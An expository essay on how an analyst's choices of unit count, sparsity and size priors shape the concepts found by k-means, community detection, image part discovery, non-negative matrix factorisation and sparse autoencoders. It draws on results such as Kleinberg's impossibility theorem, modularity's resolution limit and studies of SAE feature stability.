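# How the analyst's choice of granularity shapes the concepts that decomposition methods find

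## What does a decomposition method do, and which settings fix how fine its pieces are?

A decomposition method describes data with a limited set of learned units. Statisticians use such methods to sort records into clusters. Computer-vision researchers use them to divide photographs of birds into beaks, wings and tails, neuroscientists to separate brain recordings into components, and people who study neural networks to break a network's internal activity into features. Before running the method, the researcher sets some numbers, most importantly how many units it may return. These numbers largely determine the granularity of the result, meaning how broad or narrow the units are. For example, a clustering program will divide the same data into five clusters or fifty, depending on the number the researcher sets.

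This matters mainly when someone claims that the units belong to the thing under study, rather than using them as a convenience. For example, someone might decompose a language model's activity into certain categories and conclude that the model itself sorts the world that way.

### Clusters, parts and dictionaries

Clustering is the simplest case. Take a long list of people's heights and ask for three groups. The k-means algorithm places three centres on the scale, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. For items $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and centres $c_1,\dots,c_k$, it looks for the centres that minimise

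$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\|x_i-c_j\|^2 .$$

The result is a short, a medium and a tall group. If the analyst asks for five groups instead, the method moves both existing boundaries as well as adding two new ones.

Part discovery does much the same with regions of images. A neural network first turns the image into a grid of vectors, with one vector $z_{ij}$ for each location. Van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *PDiscoNet*, then learn $K$ prototype vectors $p^1,\dots,p^K$, plus one for the background, and give every location a weight for each prototype:

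$$a^k_{ij}=\frac{\exp(-\|z_{ij}-p^k\|^2)}{\sum_{l}\exp(-\|z_{ij}-p^l\|^2)} .$$

The weights at one location add up to one, and the nearest prototype gets most of the weight, so this is a soft form of clustering. When the method works, one prototype marks the beak in every photograph and another marks the wing. According to *PDiscoFormer* (2024), researchers typically set $K$ to around 8.

Sparse dictionary learning lets an item belong to more than one unit. It approximates each item as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, $x\approx\sum_j f_j d_j$, where most of the weights $f_j$ are zero. Each entry $d_j$ is a direction in the data space.

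The three methods solve the same problem and differ only in their constraints. *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) treats k-means and dictionary learning as versions of this problem, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to neural networks. The items are the rows of a matrix $A$, the units are the columns of $V$, and $U$ records how much of each unit each item uses. Every method minimises $\|A-UV^{\mathsf T}\|^2$. In k-means, each row of $U$ contains a single one and otherwise zeros, while a sparse dictionary allows several non-zero entries per row, up to a limit.

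### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the model's activations, and researchers treat each list as a vector $x$. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that learns a sparse dictionary for such vectors. Its encoder turns the activation into a longer list $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

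$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and some versions also set small positive values to zero. Each entry of $f$ belongs to one latent. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's direction, and the matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ helps determine when the latent is active. A "latent" is something the SAE has learned, while a "feature" is a property that the language model itself is supposed to represent. Whether a given latent matches a feature is an open question.

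Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)) .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without the first term, the encoder could produce sparse labels that do not preserve the activation. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) observes that for a given dictionary size, it is typically impossible to gain sparsity without losing accuracy.

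The quantity that researchers want to control is L0, the number of latents active on one input, averaged over many inputs. Early SAEs used a substitute for $S$, the L1 norm, which is the sum of the entries of $f$. It has two defects. It shrinks the entries as well as thinning them out, which harms the rebuilding. Training can also lower it without making anything sparser, by halving every entry of $f$ and doubling the length of every decoder column, so researchers usually hold the columns to length one. Later designs act on L0 more directly:

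- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest entries across a whole batch, so the average is fixed while single inputs may use more or fewer.
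- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes anything below it, and penalises L0 itself.

This approach assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a language model represents each feature as a direction in activation space. An activation is then roughly a sum $\sum_j a_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. The SAE's decoder computes a sum of the same form, and the hope is that its learned directions $d_j$ will line up with the $w_j$. There can be far more features than dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that sparse sums of these remain distinguishable. The number of latents need not equal the number of features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026)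 stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the researcher picks the number of latents without knowing how many features the trained network has.

Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Several studies have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute, and evidence for one feature in one model is a poor guide to other features or models. Much SAE research takes the hypothesis as a working assumption.

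### The analyst's settings

Three kinds of settings affect granularity: the number of units, the sparsity (how many units may describe one item), and size priors (assumptions about how large, compact or frequent each unit should be).

| Method | Number of units | Sparsity | Size prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | $k$ | always one cluster per item | none stated, though squared distance favours compact clusters |
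| Part discovery | $K$ | close to one part per image location | compactness, smallest area, how often a part must appear |
| Sparse autoencoder | dictionary size | penalty weight $\lambda$, or a target L0 | usually none stated; some variants set target firing rates |

The first two settings together fix the average size of a unit. With hard clusters, the average cluster holds a share $1/k$ of the items. In an SAE, the firing rates of all the latents add up to L0, so the average latent is active on a share of inputs equal to L0 divided by the dictionary size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, 64 active per token, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The average latent therefore had to fire on one token in 256, whatever GPT-2 had learned. The data determine how widely the latents' firing rates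 spread around that average.

Enlarging the dictionary makes the average latent fire much less often if L0 stays about the same. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents and an L0 between 35 and 44. The average latent therefore fired on about one token in 22 in the smallest SAE and one in 2,200 in the largest. Firing rate is only a rough measure of breadth, since a latent may fire rarely because its subject is rare in the training text. Still, the lower rate partly explains why wider dictionaries tend to show feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent.

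Size priors act on individual units rather than the average. In vision, for example, *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Dual Representation Alignment* (2024) includes a parameter for the smallest area that a part is expected to cover. Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, say that the choice of such principles defines the nature of the parts a method will discover. SAEs rarely have an explicit prior of this sort, but their sparsity rules also encode assumptions about the data. *Priors in Time* (2025) rewrites the BatchTopK rule as a statistical prior on the latents' activity, under which activity on one token is independent of activity on the next, an assumption that fits running text poorly.

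Researchers often pick these values by convention and trial. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, uses a dictionary with four times as many entries as the activation has dimensions, and sets the penalty weight $\lambda$ to whichever of the values tried brought L0 closest to 50. For the module that produces the robot's movements, the target was about 80, and each layer had its own $\lambda$ because the same value gave very different sparsity at different layers.

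The researcher also can't choose the granularity just by minimizing the loss. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each one. This SAE would be as sparse and accurate as possible but would reveal no structure.

### Matching units between runs

To find out whether a setting changed the units, a researcher needs a rule for calling two latents the same. The order of the entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so their positions are no help. The usual rule compares decoder directions by cosine similarity,

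$$\cos(d,d')=\frac{d\cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|},$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. One can take each latent's best match in the other dictionary, or pair all the latents one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two procedures give nearly identical results.

Most studies then count a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the fraction of latents that reach this threshold, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a latent "stable" only if it reaches the threshold in all the other runs. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost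 always close to perpendicular. The analyst also picks this threshold. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for a newer model, Gemma 2.

Latents that point the same way may also behave differently, because they can be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image-processing networks. Li trained SAEs that differed only in their seed, the random starting point of training, and paired their latents one to one by cosine. Li then removed one latent's contribution from the network's activations, separately removed its partner's, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. The second change came close to reproducing the first for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the network, the layer and the dictionary size. A stricter rule, which required a cosine of at least 0.96 between the decoder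 directions and at least 0.71 between the encoder rows, predicted the outcome incorrectly for at most 3.4% of pairs. A decoder cosine of 0.7 alone is therefore weak evidence that two latents do the same job.

### Useful, stable, or the system's own

People who defend a set of units may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The modest claim is that the units are useful. A shirt manufacturer can find three height groups useful without believing that people come in three kinds. Similarly, Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. Good scores on standard tests don't necessarily show more than usefulness, and may not show even that. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random start scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

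A second claim is that the units are stable, meaning that they come back when something about the procedure changes. Whether they do depends heavily on what changes. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with identical settings and different seeds, and on average a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This result measures stability across seeds, but doesn't show whether the latents would reappear with a different dictionary size. Similarly, the height groups come back almost exactly if one draws a new sample and asks for three groups again. Even agreement between seeds depends on granularity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it falls as the researcher raises either the number of latents or the number active at once.

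A more useful decomposition can be less stable. Fel and colleagues ran k-means and principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variation, on the same activations from three image classifiers. Principal component analysis reconstructed the activations more accurately for all three, but its units changed far more between subsets of the data. Stability can also come from the procedure alone. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE variant whose reported stability came from a shared starting point that made the dictionaries identical before training.

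The strongest claim is that the units are the ones the system itself uses. An experiment with a network trained on moves in the board game Othello illustrates this. Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone. According to Lee and colleagues, the probes were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when the categories were changed to whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Both pairs of categories describe the same board, but the second was far closer to how the network represented it. Even so, a probe shows only that the information is readable, and an intervention on the network is needed to show that later layers rely on it.

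This claim is hard to check for SAEs because nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) can compare latents with the true features because they use toy data and put the features there. *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that learns only by reconstructing its input can reliably separate them without further assumptions, however well it is trained.

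Much of the early hope for SAEs rested on the idea of canonical units. Leask and colleagues use the term for a hypothetical set of units that is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes everything the model represents), and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If such a set existed and a method could find it, the analyst would no longer have to choose a granularity, because a dictionary that was too small would leave units out and one that was large enough would hold them all. A model could have its own categories without meeting this standard. For instance, it might use both "animal" and "dog", even if both could be broken down further.

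## Can the data alone settle how many clusters there are?

In clustering, the analyst sets the granularity by choosing the number of clusters, $k$. Running k-means with several values of $k$ and keeping the one with the smallest error doesn't work, because the smallest achievable error never rises as $k$ grows. Schubert (2022) explains why in a footnote to *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*. Adding a centre on an item that doesn't already sit on one reduces that item's error to zero and doesn't increase any other item's error. If the analyst keeps adding centres this way, every item ends up with its own centre and the total error is zero.

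A popular workaround is to plot the error against $k$ and look for an "elbow", where the curve stops falling steeply, but the curve bends even when there are no groups to find. Suppose people's heights were spread perfectly evenly between 150 and 190 centimetres. The best $k$ centres would divide that range into $k$ equal stretches, and the error would fall to $1/k^2$ of its value with one centre, or a quarter with two centres, a ninth with three and a sixteenth with four. The plot would appear to have an elbow at three or four. Schubert adds that the apparent position of the elbow changes with the scaling of the axes and the range of $k$ on the plot. He also notes that Thorndike, whom researchers usually credit with the method, already had doubts about it in 1953.

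### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Perhaps some cleverer rule would do better. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered all possible rules at once. A clustering function $f$ takes the distances $d$ between the items of a finite set and returns a partition, which is a division of the items into non-overlapping groups. The function may return any number of groups. Kleinberg proposed three conditions that a reasonable function should meet:

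- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged, so $f(\lambda d)=f(d)$. Measuring in inches instead of centimetres shouldn't create new groups.
- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which $f$ returns it.
- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together (or stay put) and items in different groups move further apart (or stay put), $f$ returns the same partition as before.

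No function meets all three conditions if there are at least two items, and the proof can be quite short. By richness, there are some distances $d_1$ for which $f$ puts every item in its own group. All the distances are then between groups, so by consistency $f$ must return the same partition whenever every distance is at least as large as in $d_1$. Multiplying any set of distances by a big enough number makes them all that large, and by scale invariance this doesn't change the partition. So $f$ returns one-item groups for all data, which contradicts richness.

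Excluding one-item groups as a special case does little to remove the conflict. Suppose items form tight pairs, with several pairs in each of a few loose groups. If $f$ can return the pairs for some distances and the loose groups for others, consistency forces it to return the loose groups when this arrangement is small enough and the pairs when it is magnified enough. Scale invariance requires the same answer at both sizes. The same conflict arises for any two partitions when one subdivides the other, so it is a conflict about granularity.

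Fixing $k$ avoids the problem by giving up richness. A function that always returns five groups can't return six, and no division into five groups subdivides another division into five. Single-linkage clustering, which starts with every item alone and repeatedly joins the two groups whose nearest members are closest, violates a different condition depending on when it stops. If it stops when $k$ groups remain, it violates only richness. If it stops when the next gap exceeds a fixed distance, it violates only scale invariance. If it stops when the next gap exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, it violates only consistency. The analyst has to set a number in each of these rules. K-means also gives up richness when $k$ is fixed, and Kleinberg showed that it can violate consistency as well.

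### Scoring partitions instead of choosing one

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, think that people have read too much into this theorem. They mostly blame the consistency condition, which requires the old partition to remain the best one after the distances change. They draw a data set with six good clusters, then move the points in the way that consistency allows, so that the six clusters gather into three. The six-way division is no worse than before, but the three-way division is now better, so it seems reasonable for a method to switch.

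They therefore restate the conditions for a quality measure, a function that scores a given partition of given data. Consistency now requires only that the permitted changes not worsen the partition's score. Richness requires that every partition, apart from the trivial ones (everything together or every item alone), get the best score for some distances. Ackerman and Ben-David prove that these conditions are compatible by giving measures that satisfy them. One is the relative margin, which takes one item from each cluster as a representative, divides each remaining item's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest, and averages these ratios. It uses the representatives that make this average smallest. Another is the weakest link, which divides the longest jump needed to travel between two members of the same cluster by the shortest distance between clusters.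 Lower values are better for both.

The k-means error always favours finer partitions, even after rescaling, so it can't determine how many clusters there are. Ackerman and Ben-David conclude that such a score can compare partitions only when they have the same number of clusters.

This reply shows that one can compare partitions of different granularity without contradiction, but not that there is only one sensible way to do so. Take eight points on a line, at 0, 1, 10, 11, 71, 72, 81 and 82, which form either two groups of four or four pairs. Two measures, relative margin and weakest link, satisfy all the conditions, and lower is better on both. The two groups are better by relative margin, at about 0.094 against 0.100 for the four pairs. The four pairs are better by weakest link, at 1/9, or 0.11, against 9/60, or 0.15, for the two groups. The analyst still has to choose which measure to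 use.

### A score with a hidden size

Some methods appear to let the data decide because they have no $k$ to set. A well-known example comes from the study of networks, where researchers look for communities, meaning groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. They often do this by searching for the partition with the highest modularity,

$$Q=\sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right].$$

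Here $L$ is the number of links in the network, $l_s$ is the number inside community $s$, and $d_s$ is the number of link ends attached to nodes in $s$. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the community. The second is the share expected if the links were placed at random while each node kept the same number of links.

Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that this score has a preferred size built into it. Their simplest example is a ring of cliques. A clique is a set of nodes that all link to each other, and in the ring each clique has a single link to the next. With 30 cliques of five nodes, each clique contains 10 links and there are 30 links between them, so $L=330$. Anyone looking at a drawing of this network would see 30 communities. The scores are as follows:

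| Partition | Communities | Share of links inside | Expected share | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cliques | 30 | 0.909 | 0.033 | 0.876 |
| Neighbouring pairs | 15 | 0.955 | 0.067 | 0.888 |
| Neighbouring triples | 10 | 0.970 | 0.100 | 0.870 |

Merging two neighbours brings one more link inside a community, which adds $1/330\approx0.0030$ to the score. It also raises the expected share, which is subtracted from the score, but only by about 0.0022, so the merger increases the score overall.

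In general, single cliques of $m$ nodes score higher than pairs only if the ring has fewer than $m(m-1)+2$ cliques, which is 22 for cliques of five. In a ring of 20, the method finds the cliques correctly. If the ring has ten more on the far side, the method merges two neighbours whose own links haven't changed. Fortunato and Barthélemy call this the resolution limit. For two communities with one link between them and one each to the rest of the network, the limit applies when each has fewer than $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links.

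They found signs of the same thing in real networks. In a network of gene regulation in yeast, the partition with the highest modularity they could find had 9 communities, but applying the method again inside each community produced 57 in total. For the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, the number went from 4 to 15. The smaller groups all met modularity's criterion for a community, with more internal links than chance would predict, even though the finer partition scored lower overall.

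A common remedy is to multiply the second term by a resolution parameter $\gamma$, which is 1 in the original formula. In the ring of 30, pairs have the highest score when $\gamma$ is between about 0.45 and 1.36. Below that range, triples or larger groups score highest. Above it, single cliques score highest until $\gamma$ reaches about 31, when splitting the cliques starts to raise the score. The analyst can therefore recover the cliques by adjusting $\gamma$, but that choice determines how many clusters are found, as the choice of $k$ does in k-means. The cliques score highest over a wide range of $\gamma$, which is some evidence in their favour, but an analyst who didn't already know the answer would have to decide how wide a range is wide enough.

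The Constant Potts Model at least removes the dependence on distant parts of the network. It replaces the expected share with a fixed penalty $\gamma$ for every pair of nodes in the same community. Merging two five-node cliques gains one link and adds 25 pairs, so it improves the score only if $\gamma$ is below 1/25, however long the ring is. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) reports a proof that this model is formally free of the resolution limit, but also notes that the formal definition is easy to satisfy. A method that returned every connected network as a single community would satisfy it too, and would never find the cliques.

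Another option is to return several levels. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) applied repeated community splitting to a ring of 24 cliques. In all three runs, the first level merged cliques and the second separated them correctly.

### Rules for choosing k

Statisticians have many other rules for choosing the number of clusters. Three of the main kinds are the gap statistic, information criteria and stability methods, and each adds an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

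The gap statistic starts from the fact that the k-means error falls even on data without clusters. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compare the actual fall with the fall one would expect in that case. If $W_k$ is the error with $k$ clusters, and $W_k^*$ is the error on artificial data with no clusters, then

$$\text{Gap}(k)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log W_k^*\right]-\log W_k .$$

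The rule picks the smallest $k$ for which $\text{Gap}(k)\ge \text{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ allows for random variation in the artificial data. It stops when one more cluster brings no clear improvement over chance. Unlike many rules, it can return a single cluster. The rule adds an assumption about what unclustered data look like, usually that the points are spread evenly over the same range as the real ones.

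In simulations by Tibshirani and colleagues, the gap statistic usually outperformed other methods. Schubert got poorer results. On evenly spread data, where the right answer is one cluster, the gap statistic returned 14 or 21, depending on the largest $k$ allowed. Schubert's article misstates the stopping rule, comparing $k$ with $k-1$, so the implementation may partly explain these results. Still, Merigo et al. (2026) also advise against relying on the gap statistic alone.

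Information criteria treat the choice of $k$ as a choice between statistical models. The analyst assumes that each cluster follows a certain distribution, typically a bell-shaped Gaussian, and fits a mixture of $k$ of them. The Bayesian information criterion is

$$\text{BIC}(k)=p_k\log n-2\log \hat{L}_k ,$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $p_k$ is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and $\hat{L}_k$ is the probability (or probability density) of the data under the fitted model. More clusters improve the fit but add to $p_k$, and the analyst keeps the $k$ with the lowest total. Minimum description length, which some researchers have applied to SAEs, rests on a similar trade-off: it favours the clustering that allows the shortest encoding of the data.

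This works well if the clusters have the assumed shape. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, explains what goes wrong otherwise. Two Gaussians can lie so close together that their sum has a single peak, and then it is unclear whether they are one cluster or two. Real data also never follow the assumed distribution exactly, and adding components lets a mixture approximate the actual distribution as closely as one likes. For example, if the heights in a single group of people are slightly lopsided, BIC may well return one Gaussian for a sample of a few hundred. It will return more for a sample of millions, because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the sample size $n$, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. The number of "clusters" therefore depends on how much data the analyst collected, even though the group is the same.

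The analyst can also choose $k$ by testing stability. This means clustering many random subsamples with the same $k$, matching the labels between runs as well as possible, and counting how many items still change groups. The analyst repeats this for other values of $k$ and keeps the one with the least disagreement. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) illustrates the idea with four groups at the corners of a square. With $k=2$, the algorithm sometimes splits the square horizontally and sometimes vertically. With $k=5$, it has to cut one of the four groups in half, and which one it cuts varies. Only $k=4$ gives the same clusters every time.

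A wrong $k$ often doesn't produce disagreement between runs. If k-means always found the partition with the lowest possible error, then with enough data it would be stable for any $k$ that has a single best partition, whether or not that $k$ is right. The square is unstable at $k=2$ only because it is symmetric. If two of the groups were nearer to each other than to the other two, the algorithm could settle on one answer. Von Luxburg calls this result "distressing", but thinks it is largely an artefact of assuming a perfect algorithm. Real k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in different local optima. For two well-separated Gaussians on a line, with a suitable way of choosing the starting centres, k-means is provably stable at $k=2$ but unstable at $k=3$, where it splits one group about half the time and the other group the rest of the time.

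Instability is decent evidence that $k$ is too large, but stability is weak evidence that $k$ is right, because a $k$ that is too small can also be stable. Von Luxburg limits the favourable conclusions about stability to data with around ten well-separated, compact clusters rather than a hundred, and calls the question of whether a data set contains 100 or 105 clusters very difficult and "pretty useless". The dictionaries in SAE research have thousands of entries, far more than any of these numbers.

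### Clusters for a purpose

Hennig thinks it is a mistake to search for a single correct rule, because people want different things from clusters. He lists thirteen properties they might want, including small distances within clusters, wide gaps between them, stability, similar sizes and a low number of clusters. Several of these can conflict. For example, a long, winding group of points may be clearly separated from all the others but have members that are very far apart. Someone who wants to show users one typical image from each part of a database should split that group, because every image needs to be close to the centre of its cluster, while someone looking for continuous regions should leave it whole.

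Hennig extends this to scientists who want to discover real groups. There are usually many real ways to divide the same things. Biologists recognise families, genera, species and subspecies, so genetic data can contain true clusters at several levels, and the biologist has to specify which level is of interest. The same question arises when researchers define cell types by clustering. Social classes differ depending on whether one defines them by ownership, occupation, education or patterns of contact. Hennig writes that researchers with such aims "should not hope that the data alone reveals real structure". He still holds that some classifications fit reality better than others, and that researchers can make clustering scientific by stating what kind of cluster they were looking for.

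von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, reach a similar conclusion about comparing algorithms. They argue that one can't judge a clustering without knowing why the user wants it and what will happen to it afterwards, so researchers should study clustering together with its end use rather than as a free-standing mathematical problem.

The best evidence that the data can settle the number of clusters is that most methods agree when the groups are obvious. Schubert ran about twenty rules for choosing $k$ on several artificial data sets. On three well-separated groups, nearly all of them returned three. The table gives results for five of the rules on three of the data sets, with a generous upper limit on $k$. The program Kneedle looks for the elbow. The variance ratio compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, and the silhouette compares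 each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

| Rule | Three separate groups | 25 groups, some touching | Evenly spread points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneedle | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Variance ratio | 3 | 25 | 20 |
| Silhouette | 3 | 21 | 4 |
| BIC (corrected formula) | 3 | 25 | 1 |
| Gap statistic | 3 | 30 | 21 |

The agreement in the first column is hard to explain unless the data contain three groups in some sense that doesn't depend on the rule. Hennig's view is consistent with this, since different purposes may happen to call for the same partition. Still, an analyst can learn something by trying several rules, and the wide disagreement on evenly spread points is a sign that there may be no clusters to find.

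The middle column is harder to interpret. Schubert generated these points from 25 groups, which is a reason to prefer 25 to the other rules' answers. But the silhouette's answer of 21 separates all the groups that stand apart and joins only those that touch. Schubert's own measure, which compares the error with what one would expect from evenly spread data, shows its largest improvement at $k=8$, where the broad layout of the points becomes visible, and its last improvement at 25. Schubert accepts that both 8 and 25 may be useful. All three numbers reflect how the points are arranged, but to choose between 21 and 25 the analyst has to decide how much two clusters may overlap.

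## What happens to image parts when their number and size are set differently?

With images, people can compare the units a method returns with parts they already recognise. Most people would divide a face into eyes, a nose and a mouth. Whether a method does the same depends on how many units the analyst asks for and on assumptions about the size and shape of a part and how often it should appear.

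### Faces as sums of parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the data as a product, $A\approx UV^{\mathsf T}$, as k-means and dictionary learning do, but allows no negative numbers in $U$ or $V$. Each row of $A$ lists the pixel brightnesses of one photograph. Each column of $V$ is a unit that can be displayed as a picture, and $U$ records how much of each unit to add. Since no unit can subtract from another, a unit that covers only a mouth is easier to combine with others, such as a pair of eyes, than one that covers a whole face.

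Lee and Seung, who made the method popular, applied it to a collection of face photographs and got units that resembled mouths, noses and eyes. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, reproduced this result but confirmed that on a second collection, in which the faces were less well aligned, the same method returns whole faces. Hoyer then added a setting for sparseness, defined for a list of $n$ numbers as

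$$s(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}-1}\left(\sqrt{n}-\frac{\|x\|_1}{\|x\|_2}\right).$$

Here $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the numbers in $x$, which are never negative in NMF, and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The sparseness is 1 if only one number is non-zero and 0 if they are all equal. The analyst can fix the sparseness of the columns of $V$, which limits how much of the picture each unit covers, or of the columns of $U$, which limits how many photographs use each unit.

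On the second collection, raising the sparseness of the units from 0.5 to 0.75 turned whole faces into local parts, and the exact value didn't matter much. On the first collection, Hoyer got parts with a unit sparseness of 0.8 and units spread over the entire face with 0.2. Hoyer also got whole faces by leaving the units unconstrained and setting the sparseness of their use to 0.8, because a unit that appears in only a few photographs has to describe more of each one. An SAE's L0 setting is closer to this last constraint, since it limits how many latents are active, not how much of the activation each one covers.

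Hoyer thinks there is no general answer to which matrix should be sparse. For example, a doctor studying patterns of disease might assume that each disease is rare but causes many symptoms. Someone looking for objects in photographs might assume that each object is rare and small.

Sparseness can also determine whether a combination counts as a unit. In *Non-negative sparse coding*, Hoyer built 3 × 3 pixel pictures from ten known features: six single bars (three rows and three columns) and four double bars, each made of two neighbouring single bars. With six units, plain NMF found the six single bars. These are enough to rebuild every picture perfectly, so more units can't reduce the error, and with ten units NMF didn't even find all the single bars. When Hoyer added a penalty on the sum of the entries of $U$, the method recovered all ten features. If every unit has length one, a double bar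 of strength 1 adds 1 to this sum when it has its own unit, but 1.41 when it is built from two single bars, each with a strength of 0.71. The penalty therefore favours a separate unit.

The double bars in this experiment were real features because Hoyer put them there. But single bars alone could produce the same pictures if neighbouring bars often appeared together at equal strength. The penalty would still favour double-bar units, so finding one is weak evidence that the pictures were made from double bars rather than pairs of single bars.

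### When NMF finds the right parts

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, worked out conditions under which NMF has only one solution and it is the correct one. Suppose an object has $p$ parts and each part can take $q$ positions. The conditions are:

- Every picture is a sum of parts in particular positions, with no negative amounts.
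- Each part in each position has a pixel of its own, which is lit when the part is in that position and dark otherwise.
- The collection includes every combination of positions.

NMF with $pq$ units must then return the true units, apart from their order and scale. But if every pixel in every picture is at least slightly bright, many different sets of units can fit the data perfectly.

Donoho and Stodden tested this on 256 pictures of a stick figure with a torso and four limbs, each of which could take four positions. With 16 units, NMF recovered all 16 limb positions but not the torso, which appeared faintly in several limb units. Every picture contains the torso and exactly one left-arm position, so NMF can add the torso to all four left-arm units and still rebuild every picture, or divide it among the limbs in any proportion.

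This theorem shows that a correct decomposition can exist and that a simple method can find it, but the analyst has to know the number of units beforehand. The units are also finer than what most people would call parts, since "left arm raised" and "left arm lowered" are separate units. Photographs of real animals rarely meet the theorem's conditions, because body parts overlap and no collection contains every combination of poses.

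### Assumptions about frequency, colour and shape

Methods for discovering parts in photographs make up for this with extra assumptions. In PDiscoNet and its relatives, each location in the image has a weight for each of $K$ prototypes. The weights for one prototype form an attention map, which shows where that part is. The method uses the map to average the network's features over that region, and a classifier identifies the species (or the person, or the type of car) from these averages. The training images are labelled by species but not by part. The species labels favour regions that help distinguish species, and the extra assumptions limit what kind of region the method can choose.

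*Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping* (Huang and Li, 2020) uses a prior on how often each part occurs. The method smooths each part's attention map and uses the highest value to measure whether the part is present. Training pushes the distribution of these values over many images towards a U-shaped beta distribution, in which nearly all values are close to 0 or 1. For birds and faces, Huang and Li chose parameters that make almost every value close to 1, so every part should appear in almost every image, which would exclude a crest that only some birds have. For iNaturalist, a collection of over 5,000 species of animals and plants, their parameters imply that a part appears in about two-thirds of images. They used nine parts for faces, five for birds and eight for iNaturalist.

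When Huang and Li removed this prior, the error in locating facial landmarks such as the eyes rose from 8.4% to 12.3%, while accuracy at recognising facial attributes hardly changed (91.5% with the prior and 91.3% without). But landmark error is a crude measure of parts. *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* reports that the position of a bird's throat alone predicts the other landmarks better than four parts from SCOPS, a leading method at the time. Huang and Li also suspect that using the same distribution for every part caused many of their failures on iNaturalist.

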